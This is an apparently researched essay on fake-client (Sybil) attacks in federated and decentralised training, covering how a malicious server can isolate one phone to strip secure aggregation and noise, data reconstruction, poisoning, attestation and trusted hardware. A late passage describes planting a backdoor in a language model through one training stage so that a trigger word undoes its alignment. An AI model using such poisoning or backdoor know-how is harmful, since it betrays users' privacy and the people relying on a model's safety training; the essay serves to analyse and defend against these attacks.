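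An outsider's fake clients have to pass attestation, but the server's own fakes don't, because the server does the checking and phones don't receive one another's evidence. Each fake can therefore be a short program on the server that uses almost no resources. With 9,900 of them, the server could put 100 real phones in separate groups at the same time, each with 99 fakes.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes other attacks open to whoever operates the server. The operator could run the same calculation with and without one person's data and subtract one result from the other. The operator could also copy that person's data a hundred times, so that noise meant to hide one contribution has to hide a hundred, or repeat a calculation with fresh noise and average the results, which reduces the spread of the noise to a tenth after a hundred repetitions.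 None of these attacks needs a fake client, so keeping fakes out would not stop them.

### What the proof assumes

The security proof for secure aggregation covers a dishonest server, but only if the number of clients helping it stays within a limit. In a group of 500 with a threshold of 334, the protocol is designed to withstand up to 166 such clients. Every sum then includes at least 168 honest clients.

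With 168 fakes, the server can recover individual updates by lying about which clients dropped out. For each client it targets, it tells 166 honest phones that the client dropped out and the other 166 that it didn't. This gets it 166 shares of each of the client's two secrets. The fakes supply another 168 shares of each, for a total of 334 per secret.

Secure aggregation is meant to reveal only the sum of the honest clients' updates. If 499 of 500 clients are the server's fakes, that sum is the one honest client's own update, so the server learns it without needing any other trick.

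The limit on helpers is useful only if the server can't create identities at will. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that clients have no clear way to set up secure channels that don't depend on the server. A phone can identify the others only by the public keys that the server passes on, and the server could replace each key with one of its own. Clients can sign their messages with keys they registered beforehand, but this only helps if the server was honest when it collected the keys, because a dishonest server could have registered its fake clients too.

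*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes that secure aggregation is fundamentally insecure against a fully malicious server unless users can rely on a trusted third party. But even when a provider trains its models honestly, an employee may read the server's memory or an outsider may break in. Secure aggregation protects users from anyone who can see what an honest server receives but can't choose the participants. The paper's further claim, that users who have to trust the server don't need federated learning, therefore goes too far.

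### Noise from clients that add none

Noise could hide the phone's update even after the server has subtracted everything else. In the Gboard system that Xu and colleagues described, however, the server added the noise, so a malicious server could leave it out. They assumed that the server was curious but followed the protocol. Only two of their more than twenty models also used secure aggregation.

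In distributed differential privacy, the phones add the noise themselves. Let $c$ be the maximum length of an update and $\sigma$ the amount of noise relative to it. A phone that trusts nobody would add noise with variance $\sigma^2c^2$ to each entry. If $M$ phones divide the work, each adds noise with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2c^2}{M-1}$$

With 100 phones, each adds noise with about a tenth of the full spread. Because the noise is independent, the sum has about the full spread. But if 99 of the phones are fakes, they add no noise, or noise that the server knows and can subtract. Only the real phone's own noise then protects its update. With 1,000 clients in the round, that noise has only about a thirtieth of the full spread.

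### Reconstructing pictures and sentences

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this weakness. The attacker is a server that follows the protocol in most rounds and misbehaves in a few, so the final model is still useful and the attack is hard to notice. The server can add fake clients, choose who takes part and change the model it sends out. The fake clients can be a small fraction of all registered clients, as long as there are enough of them to fill one round.

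Changing the model makes it easier to recover the training data from the update. A neuron in the model's first layer multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. For a single training example, the gradient for each weight is the input times a number $g$, and the gradient for the bias is $g$. If two pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.7 and $g$ is 3, the gradients are 0.6, 2.1 and 3. Dividing the first two by the third gives the pixel values.

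This fails if several pictures activate the same neuron, because their gradients add up and the server gets a blend. To make each neuron respond to fewer pictures, Boenisch and colleagues used the "trap weights" from their earlier work. The same picture can then appear in the gradients of up to 70 of the 1,000 neurons, with different noise each time. The server discards the noisiest copies, groups the rest by similarity and averages each group, which cancels some of the noise.

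The server can also get around the limit on the length of the update. The limit applies to a whole layer, so if all 1,000 neurons in a layer contribute equally, each can account for about 3% of the permitted length. If only 100 contribute, each can account for 10%, while the noise stays the same. Boenisch and colleagues produced this effect by adding a category that never occurs in the data and connecting it strongly to a few neurons, which made the data recovered from those neurons clearer.

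Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs. In one experiment, each of 50 clients had 20 photographs. The researchers varied how many of the clients were real and counted how many of the target's photographs the server could separate from the rest.

| Real clients among 50, including the target | Target's pictures the server could separate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
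| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95% for the first case, which doesn't match its table. With either figure, the server doesn't need to replace all the other clients, and the target is much safer among 39 other real clients than among four.

The attack also worked on other data. With 20 pictures per client, the server could separate about 95% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 59% of the larger photographs in ImageNet. It also recovered text from IMDB film reviews, emails and text messages by matching each noisy value to the nearest word in the model's vocabulary. Recovery sometimes failed when the model had already classified a review correctly, because the gradient was then almost zero.

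A picture the server can separate may still be too noisy to recognise, and Boenisch and colleagues set no standard for when a reconstruction is good enough. Their main picture tests also used little noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the spread of the total noise in each entry was a tenth of the longest permitted update, while Xu and colleagues used 7 times the longest update for Gboard rounds of 6,500 phones. If Gboard's noise had been divided among the phones, each phone's share would have been between eight and nine times as strong as each client's share in the test with 100 clients. The reconstructed pictures therefore don't show how much a server could recover from a real keyboard. But the flaw behind the attack doesn't depend on the amount of noise, because the fake clients always leave the target with only its own share of it.

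Boenisch and colleagues consider the attack practical for a provider that can afford the fake devices, or for a few of its employees acting together. They cite research in which two or three people were enough to approve a change to a company's code, and an experiment in which Google researchers added hundreds of artificial devices to live Gboard training.

### The artificial phones in Gboard

That experiment comes from *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020). It tested whether someone who had the finished model could extract a phrase that only a few people had typed. Its purpose was to test privacy, although Boenisch and colleagues say it was to manipulate the training. Ramaswamy and colleagues explicitly assumed that the server was trustworthy.

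The researchers trained a Spanish next-word model for three weeks, in 2,000 rounds of 20,000 clients each. Alongside the real phones they ran 189 synthetic devices, each with 200 sentences. Some of these sentences were copies of a secret phrase made of five random words, and the rest came from public text. There were 27 phrases, three for each combination of the number of devices holding a phrase and the number of copies on each device. After training, they gave the model the first two words of each phrase and checked whether the other three formed one of its five most likely continuations.

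| Devices with the phrase | 1 copy each | 14 copies each | 200 copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found |
| 4 | 0 of 3 found | 1 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found |
| 16 | 0 of 3 found | 3 of 3 found | 3 of 3 found |

The experiment shows that a provider can add artificial participants to a live system. It doesn't show that an outsider could, because Google ran both the devices and the server and didn't have to get past the checks meant for outsiders. The researchers also didn't use the devices to isolate anyone. The 189 devices could have filled every other place in one phone's group of 190, but they were scattered among 20,000 clients a round.

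The results are also relevant to poisoning, although the paper doesn't discuss it. Sixteen synthetic devices taught a production model their phrases even though the system limited the length of each update and added noise. This exaggerates what sixteen ordinary phones could do, because the synthetic devices were always available and didn't have to wait their turn as real phones do. Each took part in training about 1,150 times, whereas an average phone would have taken part about ten times, based on Ramaswamy and colleagues' estimate of 4 million devices in the population.

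An outsider with ordinary phones would therefore need about 1,840 of them, or 0.046% of the population, to send the same number of updates. That is below the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning. Changing how the model completes a common phrase would be harder, because many honest users type it, whereas nobody else was typing these random words. Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran the experiment only once.

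### Registered keys and a fair lottery

An independent registry of client keys would let a phone check that the other keys in its group belong to real devices. For Gboard, someone other than Google would have to run the registry, because Google operates the training and controls the root of Android's attestation keys. Even then, a provider could buy phones and register them. At the $25 a phone assumed earlier, 99 phones would cost $2,475, and the provider could reuse them to target one person after another.

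The server would also have to give up control over who joins a group. In a verifiable lottery, each client computes a number from its private key and a public random value that nobody could predict, and clients with low numbers take part. A short proof lets everyone else check the number. Clients have to register their keys before the random value appears, or the server could keep generating keys until enough of them won.

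If a share $s$ of the registered clients are fake, the chance that a phone's 99 companions all are is about

$$s^{99}$$

Even if 90% of the clients are fake, this probability is about one in 34,000. If 99% are fake, it rises to 37%. With 0.8 million real phones, reaching 99% would take 79 million fakes, which a server could easily create unless a good registry made that impossible. The lottery therefore depends on the registry. Phones must also require a minimum group size, or the server could falsely report that all the honest winners had disconnected.

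Boenisch and colleagues review several systems in which the server does not choose the participants. In some, users decide when to take part. Another, Biscotti, uses a blockchain to select participants whose earlier updates resembled those of others, but a fake client can send such updates too. These systems are much more complicated to run, and in 2023 Boenisch and colleagues knew of no prominent deployment.

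Zero-knowledge proofs can't replace the registry. A fake client could train correctly on known data, add the right amount of noise and prove both. The server would still know the fake client's update and could subtract it from the aggregate.

### Noise that is enough by itself

A phone doesn't have to trust anyone else if it adds the full amount of noise itself, an approach called local differential privacy. The server then gains nothing from fake clients, but the model is less accurate. In a round of 6,500 phones, the sum would contain about 81 times as much noise as when each phone adds only a share. To make the average equally accurate, the server would need about 42 million phones in every round, more than the 35.5 million available for the Japanese model.

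Phones could instead use a cryptographic protocol to generate the noise jointly, so that the full amount is always added and nobody knows the noise's value. Boenisch and colleagues considered this promising, but they knew of no such protocol for model updates and expected the overhead to be prohibitive. They advised users to join only if they trusted the server.

### Server programs that phones can check

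Google has chosen to add the noise on the server, inside a trusted execution environment, and to let phones check the program that does it. This turns attestation round, since the server now has to prove to the phone what software it is running. The system that Eichner and colleagues designed works as follows:

1. The phone receives an access policy, which lists the programs that may process its data and how often. It also receives a signed statement about the ledger, the program that holds the decryption keys.
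2. The phone checks that the ledger is running on genuine protected hardware, and that both the ledger and the policy appear in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts its data with the ledger's public key, binds the policy to it and uploads it.
4. When a program on the server asks for the data, the ledger checks that program's attestation against the policy. If they match, it releases the key and records the use.
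5. The program limits each person's contribution, combines the data and adds noise. Only the noisy result leaves the protected hardware.

If the server surrounds a phone with 99 fakes that send zeros, it gets that phone's contribution plus the full amount of noise. With 100 clients, that noise is about ten times what the phone would have added under the distributed method. Eichner and colleagues require the privacy guarantee to hold even if every other user is fake, so a phone doesn't need any information about the other clients.

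The record of uses also prevents the operator from repeating a calculation to average out the noise. In the original design, the operator couldn't erase the record by restarting the ledger, because that would also erase the decryption keys. Long training runs need an exception, because a machine may fail partway through. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because that would release the round 200 model again with different noise.

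Google first used such a system for statistics, including finding new words in Gboard. In October 2025, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues reported another deployment, for studying how people use generative AI, in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. In December 2025, the guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described model training in such environments as a promising frontier. By September 2026, Daly and colleagues were training Gboard models this way. Their access policy contains the full text of the training program, so outsiders can read how it adds the noise.

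But a phone can only check that a program is in the log, and someone else has to read the program. Google signs the policies itself. Eichner and colleagues suggest requiring a second signature from an independent auditor, though their production system did not require one when they updated the paper in March 2025. If Google signed a program that leaked data, phones would accept it, but the evidence would be public.

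The phone's side is harder to verify. The code that checks the server is open source, but it runs inside an app from the same provider, and Eichner and colleagues note that such apps may be proprietary. A dishonest provider could release the app without the check. The log covers only what runs on the server, so someone would have to examine the app on a phone to find out.

### Physical access and side channels

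All of this relies on the hardware. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the processor works as its manufacturer promises or nobody has compromised the rest of the system. If the provider is dishonest, privacy depends on the processor alone. Eichner and colleagues excluded attacks that require physical access to the machine, because these take great sophistication and have no known remedy. Researchers have since shown that physical attacks on current processors can be fairly cheap. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that limitations in today's trusted execution environments affect their security.

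Physical attacks are a particular problem here because a provider with its own data centre has access to the machines. If it extracted the key that signs a processor's statements, it could run any program and tell phones that it was running the approved one. In Gboard's newer design, phones upload encrypted training data, so a successful attack could expose the text itself, whereas in the older design the attacker would have seen only an update and had to reconstruct the text from it. Two or three employees who can approve a change to the code could not carry out this attack without access to the hardware.

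Some attacks don't require opening the machine because they use side channels, which are clues that leak out while a program runs, such as how long it takes, which parts of memory it uses or how large its messages are. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), Google researchers identify several side channels in their own system that an insider could use to get round differential privacy. They show how to protect two of them with noise and have built one of these protections into their open-source code. Fake clients could make such clues easier to interpret, because an insider who knows all the other data can attribute any unexplained difference to the target.

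Google has also begun to combine the hardware with cryptography. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a form of secure aggregation that runs inside a trusted execution environment and needs only one message from each phone. No individual's data appears unencrypted in the server's memory, even inside the protected hardware, which would help if an attacker could read that memory while the approved program was running. If the attacker could also replace the program and remove the noise, 99 fake clients would presumably be enough to reveal the one real person's data again.

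## The argument for fixing identity first

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider better attestation the proper remedy for fake clients created by outsiders. They argue that if an adversary manages to run millions of fake accounts, the provider should "prioritize improving their security attestation protocols instead of deploying FL" (federated learning). Better attestation can't stop a provider from creating fake clients on its own server, because the provider does the checking.

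### Two readings of one sentence

Taken literally, this means a provider should fix its identity checks first and leave federated learning until later. It can also be read as a defence of federated learning, because if the fault lies in the identity checks, the provider may as well keep the method.

The two readings lead to different decisions. Suppose a keyboard company discovers that a tenth of its clients are fake. On the literal reading, it stops training until it has shut them out. On the other, it keeps training with a limit on the length of every update while it improves attestation. Continuing is risky because a tenth of the clients did serious damage in some of the experiments described earlier, even with norm bounding.

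Following the advice literally is safer but difficult, because providers can't easily count fake clients. They can count the fake accounts they find, as Facebook did when it reported closing billions of them, but phones in cross-device training are anonymous to the server. A company could therefore have fake clients without knowing it, or declare the problem solved too early. It could hire outsiders to try to enrol fake clients without help from its staff, but Shejwalkar and colleagues report no such test.

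Just before the sentence quoted above, they assume that production systems have adequate protection against Sybils. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they may have known how well Gboard's checks perform, but the paper gives no figures.

### Five premises

The argument behind the advice has five premises, which appear in different parts of the paper:

1. To control a large share of the clients, an attacker needs fake clients or a great many hijacked devices.
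2. Good attestation keeps fake clients out.
3. Hijacking enough devices costs too much.
4. Anyone who could afford it would have more profitable uses for the devices.
5. An insider who could reach a double-digit share would probably control the server as well.

Besides creating fake clients or hijacking devices, an attacker could gain a large share of the clients by recruiting genuine users. A company could pay people to type its name, or a football club could ask its fans to type a slogan. According to *XFED*, a successful attack typically takes around 20% of the clients. For the Gboard model used in Portugal, that would mean some 166,000 people, which is far too many to recruit in secret. But 830 people, or 0.1% of that population, might be enough to change how the keyboard completes a rare phrase. The premise is therefore sound for attacks on general accuracy, which Shejwalkar and colleagues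 studied, but weaker for targeted attacks.

Attestation doesn't keep out every fake client, since a rack of unaltered phones passes and so does anyone with a leaked key. Cao and Gong assume that an attacker can run many emulated phones on one computer, with full control over each. They don't explain how the emulated phones would pass a hardware check, which emulators normally fail on current versions of Android. If the provider requires attestation and also limits each phone to one client, the attacker mostly has to buy phones and feed them false text, which is a much narrower attack than sending arbitrary updates from a thousand emulators.

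The claim that hijacking devices costs too much also depends on attestation. The botnets described earlier show that criminals can afford millions of devices, but most of those devices would have failed a check for a certified system.

### Whether attackers have better things to do

An attacker who runs a large botnet needs skilled engineers, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that, with administrative access to the phones, those engineers could instead steal logins, commit bank or advertising fraud, or demand ransoms. They could even get the same effect as a poisoned model by directly changing how the keyboard app behaves on those phones.

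That last substitute is much less powerful than poisoning the model. An attacker who controls 830 phones in Portugal can change the keyboard suggestions on those phones, but if he poisons the model, he may change them on all 830,000, including phones with perfect security.

The argument also assumes that attackers have to choose one use for each device. Most of these activities don't use up the device, so one botnet can serve several purposes. The criminals behind XCPE used the same TV boxes for advertising fraud and routing other people's traffic. A phone takes part in training only while it is idle and charging, so an attacker who controls it can still steal from its owner at other times.

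The operator does risk discovery. Suppose a botnet earns $1 million a year, and a poisoning attempt adds five percentage points to the chance of losing a year's earnings. The operator should then refuse any offer below $50,000. That price would deter a prankster but not a government, and an operator who expects to lose the botnet soon anyway would accept less.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to phone farms. A farm's owner bought the phones himself and nobody else uses them, so he has no logins to steal or bank accounts to empty. He can use the phones for advertising fraud or fake social media accounts, as Doublespeed did with its promotional accounts, but these probably bring in less than access to a thousand people's banking apps would.

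Some attackers aren't after money, or not directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues give an example when they explain why untargeted attacks matter. A company could gain an advantage by lowering the accuracy of a competitor's model by a few points, and the competitor might never find out. The income from stolen logins is irrelevant to such a company, because it would have no other reason to commit the crime. The cost of the attack should instead be compared with the cost of improving the company's own product.

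A political campaign or a foreign government seeking influence might want a keyboard to suggest an insult after a candidate's name. The suggestion would reach people who never read political posts, and they would be unlikely to recognise it as propaganda. The price of Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rises before elections, which suggests that some buyers want accounts for political influence and will pay more when it matters to them.

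But influence campaigns also have easier options than poisoning a keyboard's model. A post from a fake account appears at once, and the campaign can count how many people saw it. Poisoning takes weeks, and the provider may block offensive suggestions whatever the model has learned, although an attacker can check the result by installing the keyboard and typing the phrase. The existence of better alternatives is a good reason to expect few attacks on keyboards by ordinary criminals, but a weaker reason to expect none by people who want a particular model to fail or to favour them.

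### Insiders

Shejwalkar and colleagues use the fifth premise to exclude insiders. This is reasonable if the insider does control the server, because he can change the finished model directly and doesn't need to corrupt the updates that go into it.

However, large companies often divide these powers. A programmer who can change the keyboard app may have no access to the servers that train its model. The developer of a software kit that many apps include may work for another company, and could reach all their users without access to any server. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention compromised kits as a way to build a botnet, but don't treat them as an exception to their point about insiders.

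Better attestation doesn't help in either case, because the malicious code arrives in the genuine app. The provider would have to catch it before release, for instance by having several people review each change and checking every new version of an outside kit. An insider's bad release can produce the same share of malicious clients as an outsider's fake clients, but only the fake clients are a failure of identity checks.

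### Fake accounts in central training

The second reading, that the provider should keep federated learning, also depends on the premise that the alternative would be no safer. The obvious alternative is to collect users' text and train on it centrally.

Fake accounts can also poison central training, where they may be easier to introduce. If a social network trains on its users' posts, every account contributes. The spammer with ten thousand scripted accounts, who had no training clients under federated learning, would have ten thousand contributors. For a 0.1% share of the keyboard population for Portugal, an attacker would pay about $21,000 for phones, but only about $66 for the same number of account verifications at Meta's average price.

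Attestation is not specific to federated learning, so a provider can require it for central uploads too. The advice to fix identity first is therefore just as good for a company that trains centrally. The two systems differ in how much the provider can see and undo.

| | Central training on users' data | Phones compute updates | Phones upload encrypted data for training in protected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
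| What a fake needs in order to contribute | An account, or an attested app if the provider requires one | An app that the training server accepts | An app that the upload server accepts |
| Can it send a fabricated update? | No | Yes, if attestation fails | No |
| Can the provider read the training data? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the provider remove a fake's influence afterwards? | Yes, by deleting its data and retraining | Only by returning to an earlier copy of the model | Possibly, if it can still identify and exclude the upload |

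A company that can read its training text can notice a thousand accounts repeating one slogan and delete them. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that nobody can inspect data this way in cross-device training. Even where inspection is possible, it can miss fake accounts that use AI to vary the wording, and it can mistake a popular phrase for a coordinated campaign.

One of their experiments resembles central collection. In the cross-silo setting, 50 organisations each gather data from many users, a small percentage of whom supply poisoned data. Each of these users can supply up to a hundred times as much data as the average user. The attack had no impact whether they were spread evenly among the organisations or concentrated in a few, even when the server took a plain average, because the honest users outweighed them. The experiment covers a few bad users among many good ones, so it doesn't show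 how a large number of fake users would affect central collection.

A provider can avoid fake accounts by training on licensed text or by paying people to type, but the model would then miss much of what makes users' own text valuable, such as new slang.

Centralized training, the usual alternative, has the same identity problem. That is a reason to keep federated learning for its privacy once identity checks work, but not to train while fake clients are still participating, because a federated provider has fewer ways to find them and repair the model afterwards.

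### Cameras, routers and open networks

Gboard can rely on Google to vouch for a phone. Many traffic cameras and cheap routers have no comparable authority, or only a manufacturer that no longer supports them. Mozaffari and colleagues warn that federated applications built on other companies' software may also be open to fake clients, even if Gboard and Siri are not. If a device has no attestation, following the advice to fix identity first literally means waiting for a new generation of hardware.

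Since 2025, several groups have trained language models over the internet by inviting strangers to contribute their computers' processing power, either as volunteers or for pay. The training text is usually public, so this isn't federated learning in the sense of protecting private data, but anyone who can pose as many contributors can influence the model much as they could in federated learning.

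*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run without the list of approved participants that earlier projects such as INTELLECT-1 had used. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes another run, by the company Pluralis Research. The table gives the size of the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
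|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Contributors | At least 70 identifiers, with 16.9 contributing per round on average | 330 machines over 40 days |
| Hardware | At least eight Nvidia B200 processors each | Mostly consumer graphics cards |
| What limits strangers | A score for each contribution | Admission by the operator |

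In Covenant-72B, at most 20 participants contributed to a round, so each one supplied at least 5% of the average, and a malicious share of 0.1% wasn't possible. A program called a validator decided whose updates counted. It applied each participant's update to the model and measured whether the model's errors on a small sample of text went down. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the participant got a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work.

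This resembles the resource tests that Douceur studied but avoids some of their weaknesses. Everyone has to train during the same 20 minutes and on different text, so one set of processors can't easily do the work of two participants. An attacker with twice the hardware can still pass as two, as Douceur predicted, but would need at least 88 B200 processors to fill 11 of the 20 places. The expense of the hardware takes the place of an identity check. This would be useless for a keyboard, where an honest participant may own only a cheap phone.

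The validator can do this because it has the text, which Gboard's server isn't allowed to access. But a lower error on a sample of ordinary text doesn't rule out a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers.

Nobody knows how many people were behind the 70 identifiers. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identifier can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identifiers, so the true number could be below 70.

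Pluralis Research called its run permissionless, but an Authorizer decided which machines could join. Avraham and colleagues describe it as a "single admission and trust authority". It checks whether a machine is fast enough and runs an unmodified copy of the software, then signs a credential that other participants can verify. Credentials expire quickly, so the operator can expel a participant by refusing to renew one. The section on admission doesn't explain how the software check would work against an owner with full control of the machine, which is the problem that secure hardware solves on phones.

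The operator also kept the most sensitive jobs. The model had seven consecutive stages, with copies of each on several machines. Outside contributors could hold only the middle stages, and only the operator's machines averaged the copies. This was partly for reliability, since a home computer may disconnect at any moment. Still, the project had every reason to advertise its openness and found it needed someone to decide who could join, which is good evidence for fixing identity first.

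Restricting strangers to the middle stages doesn't remove the danger. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, found that an attacker who controls one middle stage can plant a backdoor in a finished language model during further training. A trigger word then cut the model's rate of aligned behaviour from 80% to 6%, and the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after additional safety training. In a system like Pluralis-8B, honest copies of the same stage would dilute the attacker's changes, unless the attacker controlled most of the copies under different names. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, found a similar weakness in networks whose members learn from one another's answers. They also found filters that stopped all but one of their attacks.

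Joining under many names may also let one person collect every stage of a divided model and assemble the whole, although each participant was supposed to hold only a piece. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes repeatedly scrambling the connections between stages so that pieces collected at different times no longer fit together, while the model's output stays almost unchanged. This defense assumes that most participants are honest, which again depends on limiting how many names one person can use.

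A network without a gatekeeper can try to give newcomers less power. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), participants vote on whether to accept a new version of the model. With one vote per identity, the vote fails once the Sybils outnumber the honest participants. Requiring a puzzle for each identity that takes five seconds of computing time slows an attacker only slightly, because one processor core could solve it for 17,280 identities a day. Weighting votes by past contributions did better than the puzzle in the paper's tests. But each newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so if the maximum is 1, two new Sybils count as much as the most trusted participant. A patient attacker could also contribute honestly until the Sybils had earned higher reputations.

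### The price of stricter attestation

A provider that takes the advice will probably demand stronger evidence from each phone, and some honest phones can't supply it. Excluding them can even raise the malicious share. Let $F$ be the number of fake clients and $N$ the number of genuine ones, and suppose that a fraction $f$ of the fakes and a fraction $h$ of the genuine clients pass the new check. The ratio of fake to genuine clients then changes from

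$$\frac{F}{N} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{f}{h}\cdot\frac{F}{N}$$

so the check helps only if it removes a larger proportion of the fakes than of the honest clients.

Suppose a population has 830,000 genuine phones and 100,000 fakes, a malicious share of 10.8%. A new rule then excludes 14.5% of the genuine phones, the loss Google expected from its stricter "strong" label. If the rule also excludes half the fakes, the malicious share falls to 6.6%. If the attacker keeps his phones up to date and all of them pass, it rises to 12.4%.

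The excluded phones tend to be older and cheaper, so the model would learn less from people who can't afford a new phone or don't want one. This harms each of them less than exclusion from a banking app would, because the keyboard still works. But it may be worse at predicting what they and their friends write, and the provider may not notice.

Device attestation can also exclude phones that run alternative operating systems. GrapheneOS, for example, is a version of Android focused on privacy and security. A phone that runs it may be better protected than most, but Google hasn't certified the system, so the phone can't get the "device" label from Play Integrity. A provider that verifies Android's hardware certificates itself could accept such phones, because the certificate identifies the key that signed the operating system. The provider would then have to decide which systems to trust and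 keep that list up to date.

Stricter attestation also makes providers more dependent on Google and Apple. If a rival keyboard maker uses Play Integrity, Google decides which of that company's users have acceptable phones, and it can change the rules, as it did for all apps in May 2025. Checking the hardware certificates directly avoids Google's verdict but still relies on Google's root key. On iPhones, the provider has to rely on Apple. Gboard becomes only slightly more dependent, since Google already runs both the keyboard and the checks, but a smaller company could lose some of the phones it trains on because of a decision it had no say in.

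A provider could accept updates from phones that fail attestation but limit their influence. It could average the updates from attested phones and those from all other phones separately, then give the second average a weight of, say, 5%. If the length of each update were limited to $\tau$, the phones without attestation could move the model by at most $0.05\tau$ per round, however many of them were emulators. This would also work with secure aggregation, because the server needs only one sum from each group, although someone other than the phone would have to enforce the limit on length. Users of old phones and alternative systems would still have some influence on the model, but a large number of fake clients could outweigh them in the second average.
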